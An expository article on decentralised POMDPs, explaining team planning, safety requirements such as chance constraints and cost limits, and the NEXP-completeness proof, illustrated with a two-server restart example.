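# Safety guarantees for cooperating AI agents that each see only part of the situation

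## Agents that share a goal but see different things

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is a mathematical model of a team whose members work for one shared reward. Each member chooses its actions using only its own observations, which may cover only part of the situation. Researchers use the model to study robots that clear rubbish from an office, sensors that track an intruder, and computers that share a network connection. According to *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016), the idea goes back to the 1950s and 1960s, when Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied teams that make a single joint decision, and control theorists later added systems that change over time.

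*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, gave the definition now in use for such teams and proved that finding the best plan for one is extremely hard in the worst case. This does not by itself show that a team's safety cannot be guaranteed, because checking a plan is a different problem from finding one, and a plan can be safe without being the best.

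### The parts of the model

For example, two servers might run a service together, with a separate software agent managing each one. Each agent can see whether its own server needs a restart but cannot see the other server. Each server needs a restart with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The team earns a reward of 1 for each needed restart it performs, but the service fails if both agents restart their servers at once. The team acts only once.

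A Dec-POMDP has the following components, with the two-server version in brackets:

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to $n$ (two);
- a finite set $S$ of states (neither server needs a restart, only the first does, only the second does, both do; and a fifth state in which the service has failed);
- a starting distribution over the states (1/4 for each of the four working states);
- a finite set $A_i$ of actions for each agent $i$ (restart or wait), where one action from each agent makes up a joint action $a$;
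- a transition function $\Pr(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ (two restarts lead to the failed state with certainty, and any other joint action keeps the service running);
- a reward function $R(s, a)$, which yields one number for the whole team (the number of needed restarts carried out, so 0, 1 or 2);
- a finite set $O_i$ of observations for each agent, with a function for the probability of each combination of observations (each agent sees "needed" or "not needed", without error);
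- a horizon $h$, the number of steps for which the team acts (one).

For teams that act without end, a discount factor usually replaces the horizon and makes later rewards count for less.

The reward in the server example does not account for the failure. A designer could subtract a penalty for it, but would have to choose the size of the penalty separately, and keeping the failure out of the reward makes it easier to see when reward and safety conflict. The agents also do not observe the reward. Oliehoek and Amato explain that planners assume this because a reward can carry information about the hidden state, and the model should include everything an agent learns in its observations. If the first agent could see the team's reward after each step, it might work out what had happened at the other server.

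The ordinary transition and observation functions also describe communication. For example, if one agent has the action "mark the blackboard" and the other has the observation "mark on the blackboard", the two can communicate. The two servers have no such channel.

In Bernstein and colleagues' definition, every agent takes its first action before it observes anything. The server example instead requires the agents to observe first, a variant that Amato (2024) mentions in a footnote in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. The example can fit the stricter definition with an added opening step in which the agents' actions have no effect and after which each agent sees its own server. This lengthens the horizon by one step and changes nothing else.

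### Histories, policies and value

An agent's local history is everything it has observed and done so far. A local policy gives the agent one action for each of its local histories, and a joint policy is one local policy for each agent. Definitions differ on whether the history includes the agent's own actions. This makes no difference for deterministic policies, since an agent that knows its policy can reconstruct its actions from its observations. When the horizon is finite, a planner can also ignore randomised policies without losing anything, because at least one of the best joint policies is deterministic.

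In the server example, each agent has two possible histories, "needed" and "not needed", and so four local policies: always restart, never restart, restart when needed, and restart when not needed. The pair has 4 × 4 = 16 joint policies. A single operator watching both servers would face four combinations of observations and could answer each with any of four joint actions, which makes 4⁴ = 256 rules. The two agents, acting separately, can carry out only 16 of these. For example, they cannot follow the sensible rule of restarting the first server if it needs it and otherwise restarting the second if that one does, because the second agent would have to see the first server.

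The value of a joint policy is the team's expected total reward. Suppose each agent restarts its own server exactly when that server needs it. The team then earns 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the four equally likely starting states, so the value is 1. No other joint policy has a higher value, but this one brings the service down in the fourth state. If the second agent always waits instead, the value drops to 1/2.

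For longer horizons Oliehoek and Amato compute the value step by step. Write $\pi$ for the joint policy and $\bar{o}$ for the joint history, meaning the local observation histories of all the agents side by side. Then

$$V^{\pi}(s,\bar{o}) = R(s,\pi(\bar{o})) + \sum_{s'} \sum_{o} \Pr(s',o \mid s,\pi(\bar{o}))\, V^{\pi}(s',\bar{o}o).$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The double sum covers every possible next state and every combination of observations the agents might then receive, and weights the value that follows each outcome by that outcome's probability. At the last step, only the first term remains. Averaging the result over the starting states, and over the first observations if the agents receive any before acting, gives the value of the whole policy. Once the joint policy is fixed, this calculation involves no further decisions, so the team and its surroundings form an ordinary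 random process in which each state pairs a state of the world with a joint history.

A standard test problem called Dec-Tiger shows why an agent may need to remember its whole history. Two agents stand before two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each step, each agent can open a door or listen. The team loses 1 point each time an agent listens. When both listen, each independently hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. The team gains 20 points if both agents open the treasure door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors. With three steps, the best joint policy has each agent listen twice and then open a door only if it heard the tiger on the same side both times. An agent that remembered only its latest observation could not follow this policy.

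A single agent that sees only part of the situation can compress its history into a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and update it by Bayes' rule after every observation. Members of a team cannot do this, because the update requires everyone's actions and observations. Even correct state probabilities would not be enough, because each member must also predict what its teammates will do, which depends on what they have seen. Oliehoek and Amato report that no known general summary of an agent's own history can replace that history during execution without some loss of reward.

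### Planning together, acting apart

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, point out that the limits on sharing information in a cooperative team seldom apply before the team starts acting. So a planner, human or machine, uses the complete model to work out all the local policies together, then gives each agent its own. From then on, each agent acts on its own observations. In their example, two robots that cannot see each other have to meet on a grid, and their moves sometimes fail and leave them where they were. Each robot's policy specifies a move for every sequence of positions it may have observed, and the planner has chosen the two policies to fit each other.

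Through joint planning, an agent learns its teammates' rules but not their observations. In the server example, the first agent may know for certain that the second restarts when its server needs it, but it can still only assign probability 1/2 to the second agent restarting now. The agents can agree beforehand on anything that depends only on what both will know, such as the step number. Over a longer run, they could take turns, with the first agent allowed to restart at odd steps and the second at even ones, but they cannot make the turn depend on which server is in worse shape.

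Amato describes the same division of labour in machine learning, where agents often train with shared information that they lack once deployed.

### Neighbouring models

Small changes to the server example turn it into other well-known models, and results about one of these often fail for the next.

A single operator who sees both servers accurately and controls both faces a Markov decision process (MDP), so the operator can choose actions based on the current state alone. Several agents that all see the full state face much the same problem, because one can compute the best joint action for each state and give each agent its part.

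If the operator's gauges are unreliable, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). There is still one decision-maker, and it can act on a belief about the true state. Two agents with unreliable gauges also face a POMDP if they can send each other every observation instantly, without penalty and without error, because they then hold the same information and can act as one.

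The server example is a decentralised Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP, which is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. Neither agent knows whether both servers need a restart. They could find out by pooling their observations, but they have no chance to do so. If each gauge were wrong one time in ten, even the pooled observations would leave doubt, and the example would be a Dec-POMDP but not a Dec-MDP. In the worst case, planning for a Dec-MDP is not much easier than planning for a general Dec-POMDP. Oliehoek and Amato take this as a sign that much of the difficulty comes from the agents being separated, and not only from hidden facts about the world.

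Finally, suppose the owners of the servers are rivals, and each agent earns reward only for its own server. This is a partially observable stochastic game, which has the same states, transitions and observations as a Dec-POMDP but a separate reward function for each agent. Without a shared reward, there is no single standard for which joint policy is best. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. There may be many equilibria and no clear way to pick one. Everything said about Dec-POMDPs assumes that the agents share a goal, which avoids this problem.

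### How many joint policies there are

With a finite horizon, the number of deterministic joint policies is finite, so in principle a planner can list them all, compute the value of each and keep the best. This takes about a minute by hand for the two servers, but it quickly becomes impractical for larger problems.

Take two agents with two actions and two observations each, and let them act for three steps, the first time before they have observed anything. An agent then has one empty history, two histories of length one and four of length two, which makes 7. A local policy picks one of two actions for each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 local policies per agent and 128² = 16,384 joint policies. At horizon 5 an agent has 31 histories and 2³¹ local policies, and the pair has 2⁶² joint policies, about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. A computer that evaluated a billion of them every second would need some 146 years. (If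 the agents observe something before their first action, as the server agents do, the numbers are larger still. At horizon 3 there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 histories, and each agent alone has 16,384 local policies.)

In general, an agent with $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ observations, where $|O|$ is at least 2, has $(|O|^h - 1)/(|O| - 1)$ histories at horizon $h$ under the first convention. The number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. It then stands in the exponent of the number of policies,

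$$|A|^{\,n(|O|^h-1)/(|O|-1)} \text{ joint policies for } n \text{ agents,}$$

which makes that number doubly exponential. Oliehoek and Amato list the totals for several test problems with two agents. In Broadcast Channel, a close relative of the server example, two nodes share a line and a message gets through only if one of them sends at a time. In Cooperative Box Pushing, two robots move boxes on a grid and must push the large ones together.

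| Problem | Actions per agent | Observations per agent | Horizon 2 | Horizon 4 | Horizon 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast Channel | 2 | 2 | 64 | 1.07 × 10⁹ | 8.51 × 10³⁷ |
| Dec-Tiger | 3 | 2 | 729 | 2.06 × 10¹⁴ | 1.31 × 10⁶⁰ |
| Cooperative Box Pushing | 4 | 5 | 1.68 × 10⁷ | 6.96 × 10¹⁸⁷ | 1.96 × 10⁴⁷⁰³ |

The number of joint policies grows exponentially with the number of agents. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) gives an example with twelve agents, each with two actions and two observations. Each agent has 8 policies for two steps, so there are 8¹², or nearly 69 billion, joint policies.

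These numbers are a reason not to search by listing every possibility, but they do not show that the problem itself is hard. An MDP with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ ways of assigning an action to each state, yet standard algorithms find the best one easily because they can improve the choice in each state without going through the combinations. A clever method might do the same for teams, and ruling that out requires a proof from complexity theory.

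### Complexity classes

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. Difficulty is usually measured by the worst case, which is the hardest input of each length. A problem can be very hard by this measure even if many of its inputs, including the two-server example, are easy.

Complexity theory mostly classifies yes-or-no questions, so Bernstein and colleagues framed the planning problem as one, asking whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with a value of at least a given number $K$. Finding the best joint policy is at least as hard as answering this question, because comparing the best policy's value with $K$ gives the answer.

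P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Planning for an MDP is in P. NP contains the problems whose yes-answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time, given a short proof. An example is deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, where the assignment is the proof. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The threshold question for a POMDP is in PSPACE if the horizon is finite and short. EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, where the number of steps is at most 2 raised to a power of the input length. NEXP is the exponential-time version of NP. It contains the problems whose yes-answers an algorithm can check in exponential time,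 given a proof that may be exponentially long.

A written-out joint policy is a proof of that kind, with one line for every local history of every agent. The threshold question for teams with a short finite horizon is therefore in NEXP, and Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is NEXP-complete even with two agents.

A problem is hard for a class if one can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it, so that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is called complete, and is among the hardest problems in the class.

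Each class in the order P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP includes the ones before it, but theorists have proved few of these inclusions to be strict. They know that P differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP. They believe that EXP and NEXP differ but have no proof. Whether P equals NP is also open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that many regard the conjecture that they differ as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November 2026. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, this is the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations that build polynomials by addition and multiplication. It does not settle whether P equals NP. The hardness of planning for teams does not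 depend on that question, because P and NEXP are already proved to differ.

Some problems lie outside all these classes because they are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves them correctly on every input, however much time and memory it uses. In the classic example, David Hilbert asked for a procedure that would determine whether any given statement of first-order logic, a language that can express most of mathematics, is valid (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computability and Complexity*). Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Planning can also be undecidable when the horizon is infinite, even for a single agent with partial observations.

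## What a safety guarantee for a team can mean

The threshold question for teams is only about reward. Whoever runs the two servers may care more about how often the service goes down, and the reward alone does not determine that. Researchers who work on safe agents use at least four requirements, and a joint policy can meet one while badly failing another.

### Four kinds of requirement

The strictest requirement is that the team never reaches certain bad states. Computer scientists call this a safety property. In the formal definition, which Alpern and Schneider (1985) discuss in *Defining Liveness*, a run of a system is an infinite sequence of states $\sigma$ (a run that stops repeats its last state forever), and a property $P$ is the set of acceptable runs. $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

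$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, i \ge 0 \;\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any continuation. In words, every unacceptable run goes wrong at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can put it right. One example is mutual exclusion, which forbids two processes from being in their critical sections at the same time. The rule that the two agents must not restart their servers at once has the same form. Other examples, such as serving requests in order of arrival, depend on the past as well as the present, but a modeller can usually store the relevant part of the past in the state and then speak only of bad states.

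A safety property never requires anything good to happen, so two agents that always wait are safe. Alpern and Schneider call requirements that something good happen liveness properties, and prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

A weaker requirement, called a chance constraint, is that the probability of the team reaching a bad state at any time during a run is at most $\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses one to require that a robot avoid collisions for a whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. In a finite model with a finite horizon, setting $\delta$ to zero gives back the strict requirement.

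A designer can instead attach a cost to each bad event and limit the expected total. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, write this out for a Dec-POMDP. The team maximises its expected reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $c_t$ is the team's cost at step $t$ and $d$ is the limit. This form is popular partly because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so many methods for one carry over to the other.

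The expected cost bounds the probability of reaching a bad state, but not the reverse. If every step in a bad state costs 1, the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most the expected number of steps spent in one, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) prove in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A limit of 0.01 on the expected number of outages therefore also keeps the probability of an outage at or below 0.01, but a limit of 1 or more gives no useful bound. Suppose an operator restores the service after each outage and the agents run for 100 rounds. One joint policy might cause exactly one outage in every run, and another might cause 100 outages in one run out of 100 and none in the rest. Both average one outage per run, but the probability of an outage is 1 under the first policy and 1/100 under the second.

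A policy that exactly meets a limit on expected damage can still do very different amounts of damage from run to run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which going left earns a reward of 1 and does one unit of damage, while going right stops both the reward and the damage. Under a hard limit of 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If the limit of 5 applies only to the expected damage, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time, and about a third of its runs exceed 5 units.

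The last option is to subtract a penalty for bad events from the reward, without setting a limit on them. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this is often the wrong choice when a requirement is not negotiable, because a penalty sets how much safety can be traded for performance but doesn't fix the level of safety. Lowering the penalty also relaxes the requirement, and the change can look like routine tuning. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) argue that no penalty is appropriate for a driverless car's collision. The penalty would have to be infinite, which a learning algorithm cannot handle in practice, and the agent would have to crash to learn about it.

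### The two servers under each requirement

In the one-round server example, if at least one server needs a restart, a single controller that sees both can restart one that does. This controller earns 3/4 on average and never causes an outage.

The two agents cannot match this in one round. If each agent restarts its server for at least one of its two possible observations, both restart together with probability at least 1/4, because every combination of observations has probability 1/4. A joint policy without outages must therefore have one agent that never restarts. The best such policy lets the other agent restart when needed, which earns 1/2. Randomising independently does not help, because if both agents restart with positive probability, they will sometimes restart together.

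If the owner tolerates an outage probability of $\delta \le 1/4$, the best value is $1/2 + 2\delta$. One agent restarts its server whenever needed, and the other does so with probability $4\delta$ when needed. At $\delta = 1/8$, that probability is 1/2 and the value is 3/4. (A single round can have at most one outage, so limiting the expected number of outages is the same as limiting the outage probability.) Randomised policies matter here because no deterministic joint policy has an outage probability strictly between 0 and 1/4, whereas a planner that only maximises reward can ignore them.

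Suppose each outage carries a penalty $C$ and there is no other safety requirement. If each agent restarts exactly when its server needs it, outages occur in one round out of four and the value is $1 - C/4$. The safe alternative has value 1/2, so the unsafe policy is optimal whenever $C$ is below 2. The single controller stops causing outages as soon as $C$ exceeds 1, so a designer who tested the penalty only on that controller would underestimate the penalty the two agents need. With $C = 1.5$, the service never fails under the optimal controller but fails a quarter of the time under the optimal policy for the two agents.

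No penalty makes the policy with an outage probability of 1/8 the only optimum, either. The optimal policy has outages in a quarter of rounds when the penalty is below 2 and none when it is above 2. At exactly 2, several policies tie, including the one the owner wants. Ramirez and colleagues give a small non-convex problem in which the desired solution is not even tied for optimal at any fixed penalty.

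Some training methods adjust the penalty as they go, raising it while the team exceeds its limit. Theory supports this for a single agent with a limit on expected cost: under standard conditions, some penalty weight makes the best penalized value equal the best value within the limit. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) prove in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that no such weight may exist for a team, even when every agent sees the full state. The single-agent theory depends on mixing plans in any proportion, which agents that choose independently generally cannot do with joint plans unless they share a source of randomness. In one of the paper's examples, the gap between the best penalized value and the best value within the limit is 3/4.

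Limits are also hard to meet in practice. Shmueli and Shperberg trained teams to fight battles in the game StarCraft with a limit on casualties, using a penalty that was adjusted according to the casualties measured. Given equal amounts of training interaction, neither their method nor the two they compared it with met a limit of zero casualties. Their method met 5 of 12 looser limits. In a separate test on one task, they fixed the penalty at five times the level at which casualties and reward count equally, and the agents avoided combat and won no battles. Joint policies that meet the limits may still exist, since these results only cover what training found within the training interaction allowed.

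A little more time can remove the conflict between reward and safety. In a two-round version of the server example, a server that needs a restart keeps needing it until it gets one, and no new needs arise. If the first agent acts only in round one and the second only in round two, every needed restart happens without an outage. The team then earns 1 on average, which is the most any controller could earn because only one restart is needed on average. Any positive penalty now makes a safe policy optimal, whereas one round required a penalty of at least 2. The right penalty therefore depends on the number of rounds as well as on how bad an outage is.

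### Existence, synthesis and verification

Each requirement gives rise to three problems. Existence is the question of whether any joint policy meets the requirement. Synthesis is the task of producing such a policy or showing that there is none. Verification is the task of checking whether a given joint policy meets the requirement.

In one round, a policy with no outages and a value of at least 3/4 exists for the single controller but not for the two agents. If the value only has to be 1/2, synthesis could return the joint policy in which the first agent restarts when needed and the second always waits. To verify the policy under which both agents restart when needed, a checker goes through the four starting states and finds an outage in the last one. This rules out only that joint policy, since 7 of the 16 deterministic joint policies never cause an outage.

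Melcer and colleagues state the strict requirement as a synthesis problem for agents with different observations. Their model specifies which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities. The task is to give each agent a rule for which actions it may take after each of its own observations, so that the team cannot reach a bad state and every agent always has a permitted action.

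The tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, by Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), shows how far the answers can differ. It applies Storm, a program that checks properties of models with chance events, to Orchard, a cooperative children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Storm computes a strategy that wins with probability 0.63, the highest possible. That strategy gives the players a 0.77 probability of picking all the cherries before the raven arrives. Another strategy, chosen for picking the cherries, raises this to 0.91. If the requirement for the cherries were a probability of at least 0.9, the first strategy would fail verification even though a suitable one exists.

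Model checkers can also test whether every possible policy meets a requirement. A positive result would be very useful for agents that learn, because it would hold whatever they learned. The server model fails this test because nothing in it stops both agents from restarting.

### What every guarantee is relative to

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) builds a guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also treats the guarantee as conditional, describing formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". It adds that methods at the time could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier AI systems.

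A guarantee about probabilities is sensitive to the probabilities assumed in the model. If each server needed a restart with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the policy of restarting when needed would cause outages in 36% of rounds instead of 25%. If both servers always needed restarts at the same time, the original probability of 0.5 would lead to outages in half of all rounds. In the Orchard game, Volk and colleagues replaced the probability of 1/6 for each face of the die with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best achievable probability of winning was then 0.43 under the probabilities least favourable to the players and 0.80 under the most favourable.

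One remedy is to plan for the worst case. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, describe methods that take a whole set $\mathcal{M}$ of models and look for

$$\arg\max_{\pi} \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{P}^{M}_{\pi}[\varphi],$$

the policy with the highest probability of meeting the requirement $\varphi$ in the least favourable model. If that probability is high enough, the guarantee covers every model in the set. It still does not cover a possibility that all of them leave out.

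The strict requirement depends less on exact probabilities, because it only matters which transitions are possible. Taking turns to restart the servers is safe however often they need restarts. But this safety depends on the agents agreeing what round it is. If the second agent's clock runs one round ahead, both may restart in round one and take the service down. The proof of safety remains correct even then, because the model doesn't include clock errors.

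A specification can also be wrong or incomplete. For example, the rule "Never restart both at once" does not cover a server that fails because nobody restarted it. Melcer and colleagues warn that users may trust a protected system too much when the model or specification contains a mistake, or when the software that computed the protection has a bug. They recommend redundant safeguards.

Finally, the guarantee requires every agent to follow its policy, which Melcer and colleagues assume. This is a demanding assumption for a team, because each local policy is safe only in combination with the others. For example, "restart when needed" is safe if the other agent always waits, but unsafe if both agents follow it. An operator who updates one agent without rechecking the pair loses the guarantee.

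Safety guarantees for learning methods also depend on assumptions. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method keeps violations of a safety constraint within a stated bound during training. They then use it to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that some of the theory's assumptions did not hold in that implementation.

### From hard planning to no guarantee

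Given these distinctions, a general argument against safety guarantees for teams of AI agents can start from the hardness theorems. The argument has six premises.

1. **AI teams are Dec-POMDPs.** The members share a goal, and each acts on its own local history.
2. **Optimal planning for Dec-POMDPs is intractable.** No algorithm can find the best joint policy within practical limits for every such team.
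3. **Asking only for safety is no easier.** A planner that gives up on maximising reward, and looks for any joint policy that avoids the bad states, faces the same difficulty.
4. **Checking a team is as hard as designing one.** Verification offers no way around the difficulty of synthesis.
5. **Approximate policies inherit no guarantee.** Developers use near-optimal or learned policies instead of optimal ones, and whatever is proved about the optimum does not carry over.
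6. **Neither restrictions nor run-time filters close the gap.** Limiting the kind of team, or blocking unsafe actions while it runs, does not bring the guarantee back.

Therefore, the argument concludes, team safety cannot be guaranteed.

The hardness of planning does not establish the conclusion by itself. If checking a joint policy were easy, a developer could produce one by any method, including trial and error, and keep it only if it passed. If a filter could keep any team out of the bad states, it would not matter how the team got its policies. The conclusion also does not specify which of the four requirements "safety" refers to, and a premise that holds for one may fail for another.

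*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by deriving a limit from the mismatch between how much a formal system can describe and how much information a single instance contains. That limit applies to any sound verification system whose proofs a computer can list, regardless of computing power. The six-premise argument is mainly about what computation can achieve for teams, so a fast enough way of checking teams would defeat that argument but not the limit from information content.

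## The hardness of finding the best joint policy

The argument's second premise is that no algorithm can find the best joint policy for every team within practical limits. This premise rests on a theorem whose proof shows why the problem is hard, and so how a team would have to differ for planning to be easy.

### One decision without communication

Finding the best joint policy is hard even when each agent decides only once. In *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied two agents that each make one observation and one decision and cannot communicate. A table lists which pairs of decisions are acceptable for each pair of observations. The problem is to determine whether there are two rules, each using only one agent's observation, that always produce an acceptable pair. It involves no rewards or probabilities.

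With two agents and two possible decisions each, a planner can determine whether a suitable pair of rules exists in time proportional to the length of the input. Suppose the owner of the two servers requires that whenever at least one needs a restart, exactly one agent restarts its server, and that server is one that needs it. When only the first server needs a restart, the first agent has to act, so its rule must be to restart whenever it sees "needed". The second agent must follow the same rule for its server. But then both agents restart when both servers need it, which the owner forbids, so no suitable pair of rules exists. Ruling out one of an agent's two decisions forces the other, and a planner can follow chains of forced decisions quickly. If just one agent has a third option, ruling out one decision no longer settles its choice, and the problem becomes NP-complete. Tsitsiklis and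 Athans (1985), in *Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, showed that the problem is also NP-complete for three or more agents with two decisions each.

In *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (1986), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied the version where each outcome has a cost and the agents minimise the expected cost. This version is also NP-complete, and they pointed out that it is a special case of decentralised control with a single step. Planning for teams is therefore NP-hard even with a horizon of one step. According to *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023), it remains NP-hard when two agents learn each other's observations one step late.

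In these one-step problems, the input lists every possible observation. Over many steps, a short model can produce exponentially many histories, and the planner has to coordinate the agents' actions across all of them. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this raises the difficulty from NP to NEXP.

### The theorem and its easier half

The threshold question is whether some joint policy has a value of at least $K$, given tables of the model's probabilities and rewards. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this question is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents greater than one, if the horizon is smaller than the number of states. The same holds for Dec-MDPs.

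Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their limit on the horizon is unusual. It keeps histories short relative to the input. A horizon of $10^{30}$ steps takes only 31 digits to write down, but a policy for it would be far too large to write out even in exponential time. The input lists every state, so a horizon below the number of states is also below the length of the input. The limit makes the hardness result stronger, because it shows that even short-horizon problems are hard. Membership in NEXP, however, depends on the limit. Without it, the problem is still NEXP-hard, but Bernstein and colleagues left its exact class open.

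Membership is the easier half of the proof, because a checker can verify a yes-answer from a written-out joint policy. With 50 states, 49 steps and two observations per agent, each agent's table has $2^{49}-1$ lines, or about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$, but the table's size is still only exponential in the length of the input. The checker can compute the policy's value by going through the joint histories, whose number is also only exponential. This doesn't help find the table. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) describes the bound as time exponential in the horizon "if one always make good choices".

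### Turning a tiling puzzle into a team

Bernstein and colleagues proved hardness by starting from a tiling puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. A square board has $n \times n$ cells, and each cell takes one tile from a finite list of types. One rule lists which types may go directly to the right of each type, and another lists which may go directly below it. The corner cell (0,0) must hold the first type on the list. The problem is to decide whether some arrangement of tiles fills the board without breaking a rule.

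The puzzle is so hard because the input gives the board's side length $n$ in binary. Each extra digit doubles the side and quadruples the number of cells. A side of $2^{20}$ takes 21 digits to write, but the board has about 1.1 trillion cells.

The proof converts any such tiling puzzle into a Dec-MDP with two agents. The best joint policy has a value of zero if the puzzle has a solution and less than zero if it doesn't. The method resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Each agent must name the tile for one randomly drawn cell without knowing which cell the other agent received, and the team loses a point if their answers don't fit together.

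On a 4 by 4 board of white and black tiles, where neighbours must differ and the corner must be white, the only solution is a chessboard pattern. Each cell's address has four bits, two for the column and two for the row, with the lower bit first in each pair. The model runs through five phases, illustrated here with the two addresses from Bernstein and colleagues' sample run.

1. Select (one step). A random draw picks one address bit for each agent and fixes its value. Each agent sees the bit drawn for the other agent, but not the one drawn for itself. In the sample run, agent 1 learns that agent 2's second bit is 1, and agent 2 learns that agent 1's third bit is 1.
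2. Generate (five steps). Each agent privately receives its own address, bit by bit. Apart from the two selected bits, all the bits are random, and the state keeps no record of them. Agent 1 receives 1, 0, 1, 0, which is column 1, row 1. Agent 2 receives 0, 1, 1, 0, which is column 2, row 1.
3. Query (one step). Each agent names a tile for its cell. Following the chessboard, agent 1 answers white and agent 2 answers black.
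4. Echo (four steps). The agents repeat their addresses bit by bit, and the team loses a point if either gets its selected bit wrong. A small automaton inside the model compares the two echoed addresses and records whether the cells are identical, neighbours or neither. Both agents can see this record.
5. Test (one step). Identical cells must have received the same tile, which must be white if the cell is the corner. Neighbouring cells must have received tiles that obey the rules. Otherwise the team loses a point.

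In the sample run, agent 2's cell lies directly to the right of agent 1's. Black is allowed to the right of white, so the team loses nothing. The run takes 12 steps, and it would take 84 for the board with a trillion cells.

The agents have to repeat their addresses because the state cannot store both. The large board has $2^{80}$ pairs of addresses, and the translation has to produce a model not much bigger than the puzzle's description. The repetition also has to come after the query. In a Dec-MDP the agents' observations together must reveal the whole state, so if the model compared the addresses earlier, at least one agent could learn the result before choosing a tile. An agent that knew the two cells were far apart could safely name any tile.

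The 2000 conference version by Bernstein and colleagues deals with general Dec-POMDPs, where part of the state can stay hidden from both agents. The model can therefore compare the addresses while it generates them, so it needs no echo phase. That version also covers Dec-MDPs with three agents, by adding a third agent that sees everything and can do nothing. Two-agent Dec-MDPs remained an open case until the echo phase settled it in 2002.

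### Why the agents need one consistent tiling

If the puzzle has a solution, the agents can agree on one in advance, answer from it and echo honestly. They then never lose a point, so the joint policy has a value of zero. The time needed to find the solution doesn't matter, because the threshold question is only whether such a policy exists.

The reverse direction is harder to prove. No reward in the model is positive, so a joint policy with value zero never gets a negative reward in any possible run.

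First, a policy worth zero must echo every address correctly. Suppose it doesn't, and agent 1 is the first to misreport a bit. Agent 2 knows which of agent 1's bits is due for checking, but has had no way to pass this on. Agent 2's actions before the echo phase don't affect what agent 1 sees, and during the echo phase agent 1 sees only the comparison of the two addresses, which both agents have reported correctly up to this point. Agent 1's observations are therefore the same whichever of its bits is due for checking. On the 4 by 4 board, the misreported bit is the one due for checking with probability 1/4, and then the team loses a point, so the policy is worth less than zero.

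Next, the answers must come from a single board. Each agent knows one bit of the other's address. In the sample run, agent 1 knows that agent 2's second bit is 1, while its own is 0, so it can tell that the cells differ. If the draw had selected agent 2's third bit instead, agent 1 would have seen a 1 that matched its own third bit, and could not have ruled out that both agents had the same cell. Bernstein and colleagues call a query dangerous when the agent cannot rule this out. For any cell, any dangerous query to agent 1 can occur in the same run as any dangerous query to agent 2, and the test then requires the same tile from both. All dangerous queries about a cell must therefore get the same answer, whichever agent receives them and whichever bit it has seen, so together the answers assign one tile to each cell of a single board.

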